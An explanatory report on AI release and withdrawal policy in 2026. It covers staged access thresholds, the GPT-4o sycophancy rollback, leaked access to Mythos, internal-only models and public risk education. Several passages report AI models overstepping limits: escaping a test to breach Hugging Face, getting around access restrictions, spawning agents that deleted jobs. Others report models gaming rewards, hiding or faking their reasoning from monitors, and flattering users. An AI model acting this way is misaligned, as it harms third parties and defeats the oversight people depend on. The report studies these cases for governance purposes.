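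The June directive had a similar drawback. American partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners lost it for longer, though all of them could still use older models. But both interventions led developers to make changes before wider use. It is hard to judge whether those changes were worth the delay. Anthropic's new filter blocked a technique that Anthropic considered harmless, and it also flagged ordinary coding requests more often.

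US rules also have limited reach. The Commerce Department can switch off a hosted American model within hours, but not a Chinese model whose weights people have already downloaded. A review that delays American companies long enough could push customers towards models with weaker safeguards.

The unclear legal basis is a problem for the government as well as for companies. A court might find that export-control law doesn't allow such a broad order, perhaps in an emergency when the government has a much better reason to act. Rules on publishing weights could also raise constitutional questions. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections anyway.

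Several critics of the June directive want Congress to replace these improvised powers with statutory ones. Conner proposes a power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Congress define each agency's role by statute and put CAISI in charge of evaluation, which under the executive order depends mainly on the NSA and cyber-defence agencies. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, decides which models the order covers.

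A civilian evaluator could more easily publish its methods and work with companies and foreign institutes, but it would still need the NSA's help to judge threats that only intelligence officers know about. A workable law could let CAISI order a short pause based on evidence it shares with the developer and, where necessary, privately with a judge. The pause would expire unless the government could show that the model added a serious risk beyond that of models already available. In the Fable 5 case, that would have meant testing the Amazon technique on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 within days, before the government could extend the restriction.

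## Widening access, withdrawing it, or keeping the model internal

Developers usually decide for themselves whether to widen, narrow or end access to a model, although the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A developer can also use a model in its own work and never release it.

### Conditions to settle before the first stage

Before giving the first users access, a developer should write down what it will measure, which results would lead it to widen or withdraw access, and who can order the change.

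OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents in the evidence for its risk assessments. To make decisions from such evidence, a developer has to set a threshold for each signal. The table below does this for the imagined hacking model from earlier, using invented figures.

| Signal | Widen access if | Pause or withdraw access if |
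|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Paid attackers find none that a novice could copy in 2,000 hours | One circulates publicly and the developer cannot block it within a day |
| Misuse by approved users | The developer has investigated every report from the past 60 days and found no serious misuse | It traces a serious attack to an approved account and cannot rule out others |
| Actions the user did not ask for | Monitors find no serious case in 150,000 long sessions | The model reaches a system outside its permitted workspace |
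| Repairs | Partners have fixed 80% of the worst flaws, or a competitor offers the same ability | Slow repairs delay widening but are no reason to withdraw |

The developer would widen access only if the model met all four conditions, but any one of the first three signals could trigger a pause.

Developers' public conditions tend to be vaguer. In late May 2026, Anthropic said only that it had made "swift progress" on the safeguards it wanted before a general release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). A partner could not tell from this what test result would be good enough.

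The people who approve a launch may not be the right people to handle an alarm. At OpenAI, an internal group advises leadership, which then decides. This works for a launch planned weeks ahead, but an alarm may need a response within minutes.

In July 2026, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from an internal test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. They may have seen many harmless alerts before, and the danger is easier to see in hindsight. But if the rule had been to stop any test after unexplained movement through the network, they would not have had to decide.

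Such a rule would cause false alarms, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose that pausing the imagined model for a day costs its users $500,000 in lost benefits, and that a real attack during that day would cost the victims $20 million. The pause is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1 in 40 chance of being real. Each further day costs another $500,000, so the developer should use the first day to find out what happened. The person on call should therefore be able to pause access without anyone else's approval, but restarting it should require the agreement of someone who is not responsible for sales.

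Before the first stage, users also need to know what would end their access, how much notice they will normally get and which older model will take over. Otherwise, a hospital that uses the model to monitor its network could suddenly lose that protection. In an emergency, the developer may have to withdraw access first and explain later, leaving out details that would help attackers. It can still tell users immediately what has stopped working and when they will hear more.

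### What small-scale use reveals and misses

A small trial can reveal behaviour that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial among the company's own staff of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the model got around the restrictions on outside access and published them. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

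OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can stop a session, because each step of a forbidden plan may look acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only cases that the company judged minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

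The trial worked because few people had the model and OpenAI could switch it off. OpenAI paused the model and quickly took down the results it had published, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

Small trials often miss rare harms. Suppose 200 testers each have 50 conversations with a model that fails seriously once in 50,000 conversations. The chance that any of them sees a failure is about 18%. If the developer then releases the model and people have 100 million conversations with it a day, there will be about 2,000 serious failures daily. The developer would need about 150,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure before release.

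A developer also learns little from a trial about how people outside it would misuse the model. Paid attackers can show that an attack is possible, but not how many criminals would try it or what they would do next.

Other effects appear only when many people use a model. A volunteer who maintains software can deal with one AI-written report of a flaw, but Project Glasswing produced thousands of reports and a long backlog. A developer can look for such problems during a trial by estimating what wider use would produce. If 50 partners produce 1,000 reports a month, 5,000 partners would produce 100,000 at the same rate, and the developer can ask who would check them.

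### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known withdrawal involved an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The company began sending the update to users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

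OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened. Before the launch, OpenAI had run several kinds of checks:

- **Automated tests** of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve launches tracked sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health.
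- **A trial with a small number of users**, who received the new version while others kept the old one, suggested that people liked it.
- **Expert testers**, who spent time talking to the model, had some doubts. Several were concerned about its tone and style, and some thought it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI had to choose between the good scores and the testers' impressions. It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

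A larger trial might not have helped. For this update, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also judged the new version partly by such ratings in the trial, so more users would only have made it more confident in a misleading result. A useful trial needs at least one measure that played no part in training, such as experts' ratings of whether the model corrects users who are wrong.

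OpenAI made the mistake worse by going from a small trial to all its users in about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them was in a state that made such answers dangerous, that would be 50,000 people. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% of users for a week, it could have received many of the same complaints while exposing far fewer people.

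The withdrawal went fairly well. By Sunday 27 April, feedback from users and its own monitoring had convinced OpenAI to act. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the worst behaviour. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI could do this because it hosted the model and still had a working older version.

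OpenAI afterwards promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give more weight to expert testers. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch even when the user trial looked good. Because it had not announced this update in advance, OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to act on testers' doubts is the most important of these, but OpenAI did not specify how much doubt would make it act. It could require the person approving a launch to answer any tester's objection in writing. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback early. These users may notice more than ordinary users, but they are probably also more enthusiastic about the product, and such enthusiasm was part of the problem in April.

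### When access spreads beyond the vetted group

A developer that restricts access to a model can still lose control of who uses it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices and guessed where to find the model. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

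David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies had probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model. The leak makes that more plausible but does not show that China has it.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes what may be the same episode. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outside tip in April led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use its models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and found no theft of weights or customer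 data. Meta could not contain the LLaMA leak this way because people had copied the model's weights.

The same report describes a larger failure that involved no intruder. Anthropic pays outside workers to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological and chemical weapons filters did not run on these conversations, because a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Their employers had vetted them, but the vetting was often too weak to stop even people with limited skills who wanted to build a weapon.

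Anthropic later used a model to search everything these people had written. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the rest came from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about the conversations but less so about the process, since Anthropic concluded that it probably has other unknown gaps of this kind.

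Developers tend to describe restricted access by the number of partner organisations, but the number of people with access is more informative. That number should include contractors, testers and the developer's own staff. A developer could catch a disabled filter by sending a harmless test request through every route to the model each day and checking that the filter blocks it. With this check, Anthropic might have found its gap within a day instead of eleven months.

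### Keeping a model internal

Internal deployment means that a developer uses a model in its own work, whether or not outsiders ever get access. Developers commonly do this for a while before releasing a model. In 2026, some also kept strong models internal with no plan to release them.

Anthropic's risk report described one of these, called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, producing data and autonomous work, and found it noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many tasks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that when models were tested on diagnosing the causes of research problems Anthropic had already solved, Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would mean a model could fully replace its research staff.

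Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and it did not present keeping Model 2 internal as restraint. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic may fear misuse or helping its competitors, but outsiders cannot tell which reason is right.

#### The debate of November 2026

By the autumn, people inside the leading companies were discussing whether to keep their models internal as a rule. On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who described models that were far stronger than anything on sale and that the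 companies had struggled to contain in tests.

Mills's sources gave two technical reasons for concern. Developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward. Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out before acting. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

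Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed internal-only use more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

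The article's two dozen sources are a lot for a report on confidential debates. But they were not a random sample, and some may have worked outside the two companies, so readers cannot tell from it what share of employees agreed. The article is stronger evidence that a serious disagreement existed than that the models were too dangerous to release.

#### Publishing results without the model

A developer can keep a model internal and still publish what it produces. In November, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with an unreleased version of Claude. The month before, an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical results.

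Keeping a model internal and publishing its results works well for mathematics because other people can check a proof without the model. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Outsiders got a major result and good evidence of the model's ability without being able to use the model themselves.

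It works less well in other fields. Chemists can check a proposed drug only through slow laboratory work, and publishing a list of unrepaired software flaws would be dangerous. Published results are also selective. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and Retraction Watch counted 372 on which the resulting papers offered a solution or progress. The success rate of about 9% is a much better measure of the model's ability than the successes alone, so developers should also publish the number of attempts.

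A model's results are also a poor guide to how it behaves. The OpenAI model that got around restrictions during the staff trial had earlier disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI announced the disproof about two months before it published its account of the model's misbehaviour.

#### Risks from internal use

A model kept internal may have more opportunity to cause harm than a released one, because its developer lets it work on valuable systems. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it was using Claude Opus 4.6 in research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without a person operating the model. A model in that position could alter the results of safety research, hide weaknesses in important code or corrupt its successors' training data.

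The risk of sabotage depends heavily on supervision. Anthropic considered serious sabotage very unlikely if people review everything a model does and the model cannot reliably do complex work. It considered sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though this would also depend on whether the models had dangerous goals. The Next Web notes that by August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems.

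In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by models acting against its intentions from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium" and found several of Anthropic's arguments weaker than expected.

One reason for doubt is that Anthropic does not always notice when something goes wrong. In a letter published by his office, US congressman Greg Casar summarised what Anthropic had told him about incidents in its own tests. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, until OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review its records. In one incident, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that an action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

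Anthropic uses other models to monitor much of its internal model use, and its researchers read roughly 50 of the most worrying sessions each week. But Mowshowitz describes a case in which an employee whose use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task in an environment with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that could act without asking permission, and one of them accidentally deleted other people's computing jobs. Staff discovered the problem because of the damage.

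Internal models may also get less testing. Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it widely and first tried it in settings where the company had better controls. But the review was short and relied largely on earlier versions, and Model 2 did not go through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. A developer should base the amount of testing on what a model can do and what it can access, and a heavily used internal model may need more testing than a chatbot. OpenAI applies a similar principle to safeguards for models at its Critical threshold.

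Thieves can steal a model even if nobody outside the company has ever used it. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for protecting Model 2 with security measures that were not designed to stop foreign governments.

#### What outsiders lose

When a developer releases a model, thousands of people can examine it without needing permission. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, drew partly on such evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace junior researchers. METR could compare this with its own measurements and with impressions from the model's public use. Reviewers of a model like Model 2 have only what the developer gives them.

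The information Anthropic releases may be incomplete. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the August report with the company's internal records. The published review called the draft largely faithful but identified a section that was more reassuring than the records supported. It also criticised Anthropic for removing all details of an incident that was among the most informative about the models' behaviour. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and deserves credit for publishing them, but a review by the company's own model is no substitute for an outside one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

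Fortune (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, AI executives publicly pressed OpenAI for details about what its models had done. Outsiders could not investigate the unreleased model. Officials may learn more than the public, because California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Weighing release against holding back

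| Issue | For keeping the model internal | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Customers cannot misuse the model or search for jailbreaks | Insiders and thieves still can, and outside defenders get no help |
| Pace of AI development | Competitors cannot train imitations on its answers | The developer can still use it to build stronger models |
| Power | The developer does not hand a dangerous tool to whoever can pay | One company has the best tool and decides what to use it for |
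| Scrutiny | The developer can monitor a small group of users closely | Outsiders see only what the developer shows them |
| Public understanding | The developer can still publish results and warnings | People judge AI by the weaker models they can use |

The case for holding a model back is strongest when the main danger is misuse by customers and the developer also limits its own use. It is much weaker when staff use the model heavily to build the next one. Much of the risk from the model's own misbehaviour then remains, while the developer gains an advantage over everyone else and avoids the scrutiny that follows a release. An analyst quoted by Axios in August said that if other companies slowed down while Anthropic continued internally, Anthropic would probably be the first to build AI that matches people at most work.

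Mills describes a compromise in which companies offer products for particular fields, such as science or business, without giving customers the underlying model. A drug company could submit a problem and receive candidate molecules. This would spread some of the benefits and prevent many kinds of misuse. But the developer would still choose which problems the model works on, so the compromise would do little to reduce the concentration of power.

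Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew the opposite lesson from the attack on his company. In a statement quoted by Fortune, he argued that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety and that every defender needs broad access to AI. While responding to the attack, Hugging Face's staff found that the safeguards on a leading lab's model blocked their defensive work, so they switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Their experience is a good argument for giving defenders prompt access to capable models, but a weaker one for releasing the attacking model to everyone, since that would also have equipped other attackers.

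A developer that keeps a model internal could reduce the loss of scrutiny by letting outside testers examine it on the same terms as a model awaiting release. It could also set a date by which it must release the model, stop using it or publicly justify keeping it internal. Without a deadline, a temporary precaution can become permanent by default.

The effect on public understanding is harder to reduce. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares a research run at Anthropic with the most generous $200-a-month subscription. The run produced about 31 million tokens in 36 hours, while a subscriber who used the plan to its limit would get about 3 million of similar value in that time. These rough estimates suggest that staff at the leading companies have much more computing power as well as better models. Someone who occasionally asks a free chatbot for a recipe has little reason to share those employees'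 expectations.

A developer can narrow that gap by describing a model it has not released, as OpenAI did with its August warning about Astra.

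## The case for and against public risk education

Risk education is an effort to give the public or policymakers an accurate understanding of what AI models can do, what could go wrong and what people can do about it. OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra was an example. The main arguments for risk education depend on different assumptions, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

### Why inform people?

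People have a claim to know about a risk that others impose on them. If criminals use a new model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer from a release decision they had no part in. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say in how AI develops further".

People have a claim to know about the risks even if informing them changes no decision, but they need more than information to have a say in those decisions. Companies and officials decided who would get Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6, and even a well-informed patient had no way to take part. Most people also cannot judge whether a virology test is well designed, but they can judge how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. Legislators or developers could use those judgements to set limits for a model before anyone builds it.

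A more practical argument for public education is that institutions can prepare if someone warns them, though the benefit depends on how many act. Suppose a campaign costs $5 million and reaches 20,000 organisations, and each one that responds by improving its login security avoids $10,000 in expected losses. The campaign pays for itself if at least 500 of them, or 2.5%, do so. Its warnings would probably have to be specific to achieve this. A hospital that learns attackers now exploit flaws within days of a fix being released has a reason to install updates faster, but it wouldn't know what to change if it heard only that AI may be dangerous.

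Informed customers and voters might also give companies a reason to hold back when competition pushes them to release. Customers can do this when they are affected themselves, as when user complaints helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But customers have much less reason to punish a company whose model helps someone attack a stranger's network, and strict filters annoy them, so their pressure may favour a faster and looser release.

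Voters are better placed, because a law can bind all competitors, so that no company loses sales by being careful. But the claim that informed voters would affect AI companies is largely a prediction. It also assumes that people change what they support after learning more, and research on public attitudes casts more doubt on this assumption than on any other.

The last argument is that officials who first learn about a danger in a crisis will make bad decisions. The US government's intervention against Anthropic in June 2026 seems to support this. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes congresswoman Lori Trahan complaining about the administration's decisions on access: "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research behind the government's directive,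 said almost nobody in the industry believed the directive had a factual basis.

Yet officials had been warned. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and basically told people he had created a cyber weapon. About two months later, the government still had no agreed procedure for deciding how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Educating officials early would have helped more if they had used the time to write that procedure. The warning may even have contributed to the hasty decision, since it alarmed officials before they had a procedure to follow.

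### Gradual release as public education

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models gradually is itself a good way to educate the public. It calls this approach iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, applies it to the path towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The argument runs as follows:

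1. OpenAI releases a series of increasingly powerful systems instead of one very powerful system at the end.
2. People, policymakers and institutions use them and "personally experience the benefits and downsides".
3. Society adapts its economy, introduces regulation and works out what it wants while the stakes are still fairly low.
4. OpenAI learns from the same experience and corrects its next system.

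OpenAI considered this better than planning in advance because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It said it would significantly change its plans if releasing models came to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious users or accelerating an unsafe race. It did not specify how it would recognise when this had happened.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, says the company had been so cautious with GPT-2 because it expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argued that if each system resembles the one before, developers can learn how to make the next one safe by watching people use the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

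Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the text inclined OpenAI to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His historical complaint has some merit, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months and studied its effects between steps, which looks very much like iterative deployment.

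#### What users learn

Using a model teaches people things that are hard to convey in a report. They learn that it can write a good letter, invent a legal case or agree with a bad idea. Teachers learn what it means for homework, and office workers learn which of their tasks it can do. OpenAI's argument is strongest for effects like these, which are frequent and visible and fall mostly on the user.

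Safeguards keep the public from seeing the abilities that lead developers to restrict a model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, for example, an older model answered most flagged requests. A user who tested Fable's hacking skills would have seen the older model's skills instead, and might have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated.

Rare failures are also hard to learn about from personal use. If a model fails seriously once in 50,000 conversations, someone who has ten conversations a day will encounter such a failure about once every 14 years. Only the developer can count these failures, because it can monitor everyone's conversations.

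Experience may also make people like a technology without teaching them much about its risks. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found that people with practical experience of an AI application generally view it more positively. They may have learned that it works well, or they may have chosen to use it because they already liked it. Either way, a user's satisfaction with a chatbot is poor evidence about the risk of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

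Even experts can draw opposite lessons from the same release. OpenAI's 2025 text compares ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, in which people interpret ink blots. Those who expected a sudden jump to AGI saw the release as bad for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn. This is a problem for the idea that release educates people, since what they learn seems to depend on what they already believed.

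#### When the strongest models stay internal

In its 2025 text, OpenAI said it might limit a model too risky for ordinary release to trusted users, keep it in a controlled setting, or release tools and technologies the model had developed instead of the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI called its monitored staff trial of a long-running model another success for iterative deployment, because the trial revealed misbehaviour that earlier tests had missed.

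But iterative deployment was meant to teach both the developer and society. An internal trial can still teach the developer, but the public gets no direct experience and learns only what the developer publishes. OpenAI published a useful account of the failures, but that is ordinary risk education, and readers have to trust the company's choice of examples.

Keeping models internal also makes progress look less gradual from outside. If a company builds four successive models and releases only the first and the last, the public sees one large jump instead of the three modest improvements its staff saw. Iterative deployment was supposed to prevent such sudden changes. A developer that holds models back can reduce this problem by publishing comparable test results and reporting serious incidents for each one, ideally with an outside body checking what it publishes.

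### Objections to warnings, and replies

#### Warnings as marketing

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is powerful. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likens Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's GPT-2 launch, because both companies promoted a model's danger while withholding it. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* notes that limited access can make a product feel more important and its maker look responsible. On the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) wrote that the announcement was probably somewhere between "the greatest marketing hype ever" and appropriate caution, having heard from people in the industry that the model was useful but "not magical".

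A warning can help sales and still be true, so the company's motive matters less than whether outsiders can check the claim. Outsiders could partly check the claims about Mythos Preview. Their tests gave good support to the claim that it could carry out attacks, but less to the claim that it was unusually good at discovering flaws. Even Sacks, who complained that Amodei had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington, accepted that the warning had some truth to it.

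The warning also created problems for Anthropic. PRmoment mentions greater exposure to regulation and reported talks with the EU about Mythos, and some of Trump's allies blamed the company for the closer government scrutiny that followed. These problems make it less likely that the warning was only a sales tactic, although Anthropic may not have foreseen them. A company that wants people to believe its next warning could let an independent tester announce the results first.

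#### Warnings as a bid for favourable rules

Companies that keep their weights private could gain from rules that restrict open-weight models, and in July 2026 suspicion about this became a public dispute. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reported that Google and OpenAI had joined dozens of others in signing a letter on open models, while Anthropic had not signed. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban and described less capable open models as "a public good". But he wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous, including the flow of advanced chips to authoritarian governments.

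Despite the denial, Anthropic has a conflict of interest, because controls on chips and on the most powerful models would also hinder some of its competitors. But a rule can be good even if the company proposing it would benefit. Legislators can ask whether the company also supports rules that would cost it money, and whether people with nothing to gain reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

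#### Details that help attackers

Teaching people about a danger can also show attackers how to exploit it, a problem security experts have argued about for decades. Maier (2026), in *Before Mythos There Was SATAN*, describes a program that Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released to the public in April 1995. SATAN scanned a network and listed its known weaknesses, which helped administrators but could also help intruders. The press treated its release as the end of the online world.

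Unlike the release of SATAN, a public warning about AI can describe a risk without supplying a working tool. A hospital needs to know that attacks have become faster and which updates to install, but not how to run a working exploit. Developers can give the technical details to software maintainers first and publish them after users have had time to install the fix.

A warning that leaves out the details still carries some risk, because news that something is possible can encourage people to try it, as the forum discussions about misusing GPT-2 suggested. Developers should therefore weigh what a warning would tell attackers against what defenders could do with it, and a warning that defenders cannot act on is not justified.

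#### Alarm, fatalism and rushed law

People who hear that disaster is likely and that they cannot prevent it may reasonably stop paying attention. Others may demand that the government act immediately. The events of June 2026 are a better example of the second danger, since alarmed officials acted quickly and disrupted access for users who had done nothing wrong.

Silence would not necessarily have led to better law, because officials would have learned about the same abilities later, perhaps from an attack, with even less time to prepare. A warning is less likely to cause panic if it includes an estimate of the danger, the uncertainty in that estimate and something the listener can do. A warning to officials could include a draft rule that expires after a few months unless the legislature renews it.

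A related complaint is that warnings by AI leaders have turned the public against AI. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Amodei agreed that the public's negative view was a big problem but blamed a decades-old crisis of trust. He argued that more promises about AI curing cancer would not help: "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." Amodei has an interest in this explanation, since he gave many of the warnings. But people who already distrust technology companies would plausibly discount cheerful messages as well as frightening ones.

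#### Neglect of present harms

Talk of catastrophe may draw attention away from harms that are already happening, such as fraud, faked sexual images and chatbots that encourage delusions. Experiments with readers give little support to this fear, but legislators, journalists and testers have limited time and could neglect these harms even if the public does not.

The companies' policies show the problem. Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions of severe risk leave out many lesser harms, and before the GPT-4o update, none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. The best reply is that many of the same measures address both kinds of harm. An incident reporting system can record a fraud as well as a model's escape from a test, and investigators can practise on frequent small incidents before a large one. Where money or testing time must go to one or the other, educators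 should say so openly instead of assuming that catastrophe comes first.

#### Educators with an agenda

Everyone who teaches the public about AI risk has some interest in what people conclude. Companies want customers and tolerable rules, campaign groups want donations and support, and governments want to justify their decisions. Disclosing these interests is an obvious remedy, but it may not work for everyone.

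In an experiment reported in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants read a scientific claim that another person disputed. On average, they gave less weight to a critic with a vested interest, rating their belief in the claim at 6.06, compared with 5.67 when the critic had none. Expertise made a larger difference, with average belief at 5.54 when the critic was an expert in the field and 6.19 when the critic was not. But only participants with greater scientific literacy responded to the critic's vested interest or expertise.

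Disclosure may therefore help those who need it least. Educators could instead involve people with opposing interests from the start. For example, a company, one of its critics and an independent tester could write a joint explanation that marks where they disagree. Readers could then see the dispute without working out each author's motives.

### Does more knowledge change attitudes?

Researchers use the term "deficit model" for the assumption that people oppose a technology because they do not understand it. Both sides of the AI debate are tempted to make a version of this assumption. Companies may expect people who understand AI to accept it, while campaigners may expect them to become alarmed.

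Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, combined 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries to measure how closely knowledge and attitudes are related. Each survey had a short quiz on scientific facts and questions about attitudes. For every pairing of quiz and attitude, they calculated how strongly the score predicted a favourable attitude among people of the same sex, age and education. The weighted average of their 499 estimates was 0.08. Someone whose knowledge is one standard deviation above another person's (roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth) would be expected to have an attitude only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable.

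The average conceals differences between subjects. The figures below follow from the estimates in the paper's full model.

| Quiz topic | Attitude towards | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | Genetically modified food | 0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | 0.07 |
| General science | Environmental science | −0.03 |
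| Biology and genetics | Environmental science | 0.12 |

General knowledge was practically unrelated to attitudes towards genetically modified food, while knowledge of genetics predicted them better. Allum and colleagues concluded that specific knowledge matters more. But the genetics quiz also predicted attitudes to environmental science well (last row), which is hard to explain this way and which they found strange.

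*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) later confirmed that the link is widespread but modest, using a 2018 survey of 149,014 people. People who knew more about science had more favourable attitudes to it in all 144 countries except Morocco. The standardised estimate was 0.158, close to the 0.14 for general science in the earlier study. However, the survey measured knowledge with a crude three-question quiz, in which one question asked whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine.

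Neither study shows that teaching people changes their attitudes, because people who like science may learn more of it. Even if teaching does have an effect, correlations this small suggest that a campaign to raise general knowledge about AI would change public opinion very little.

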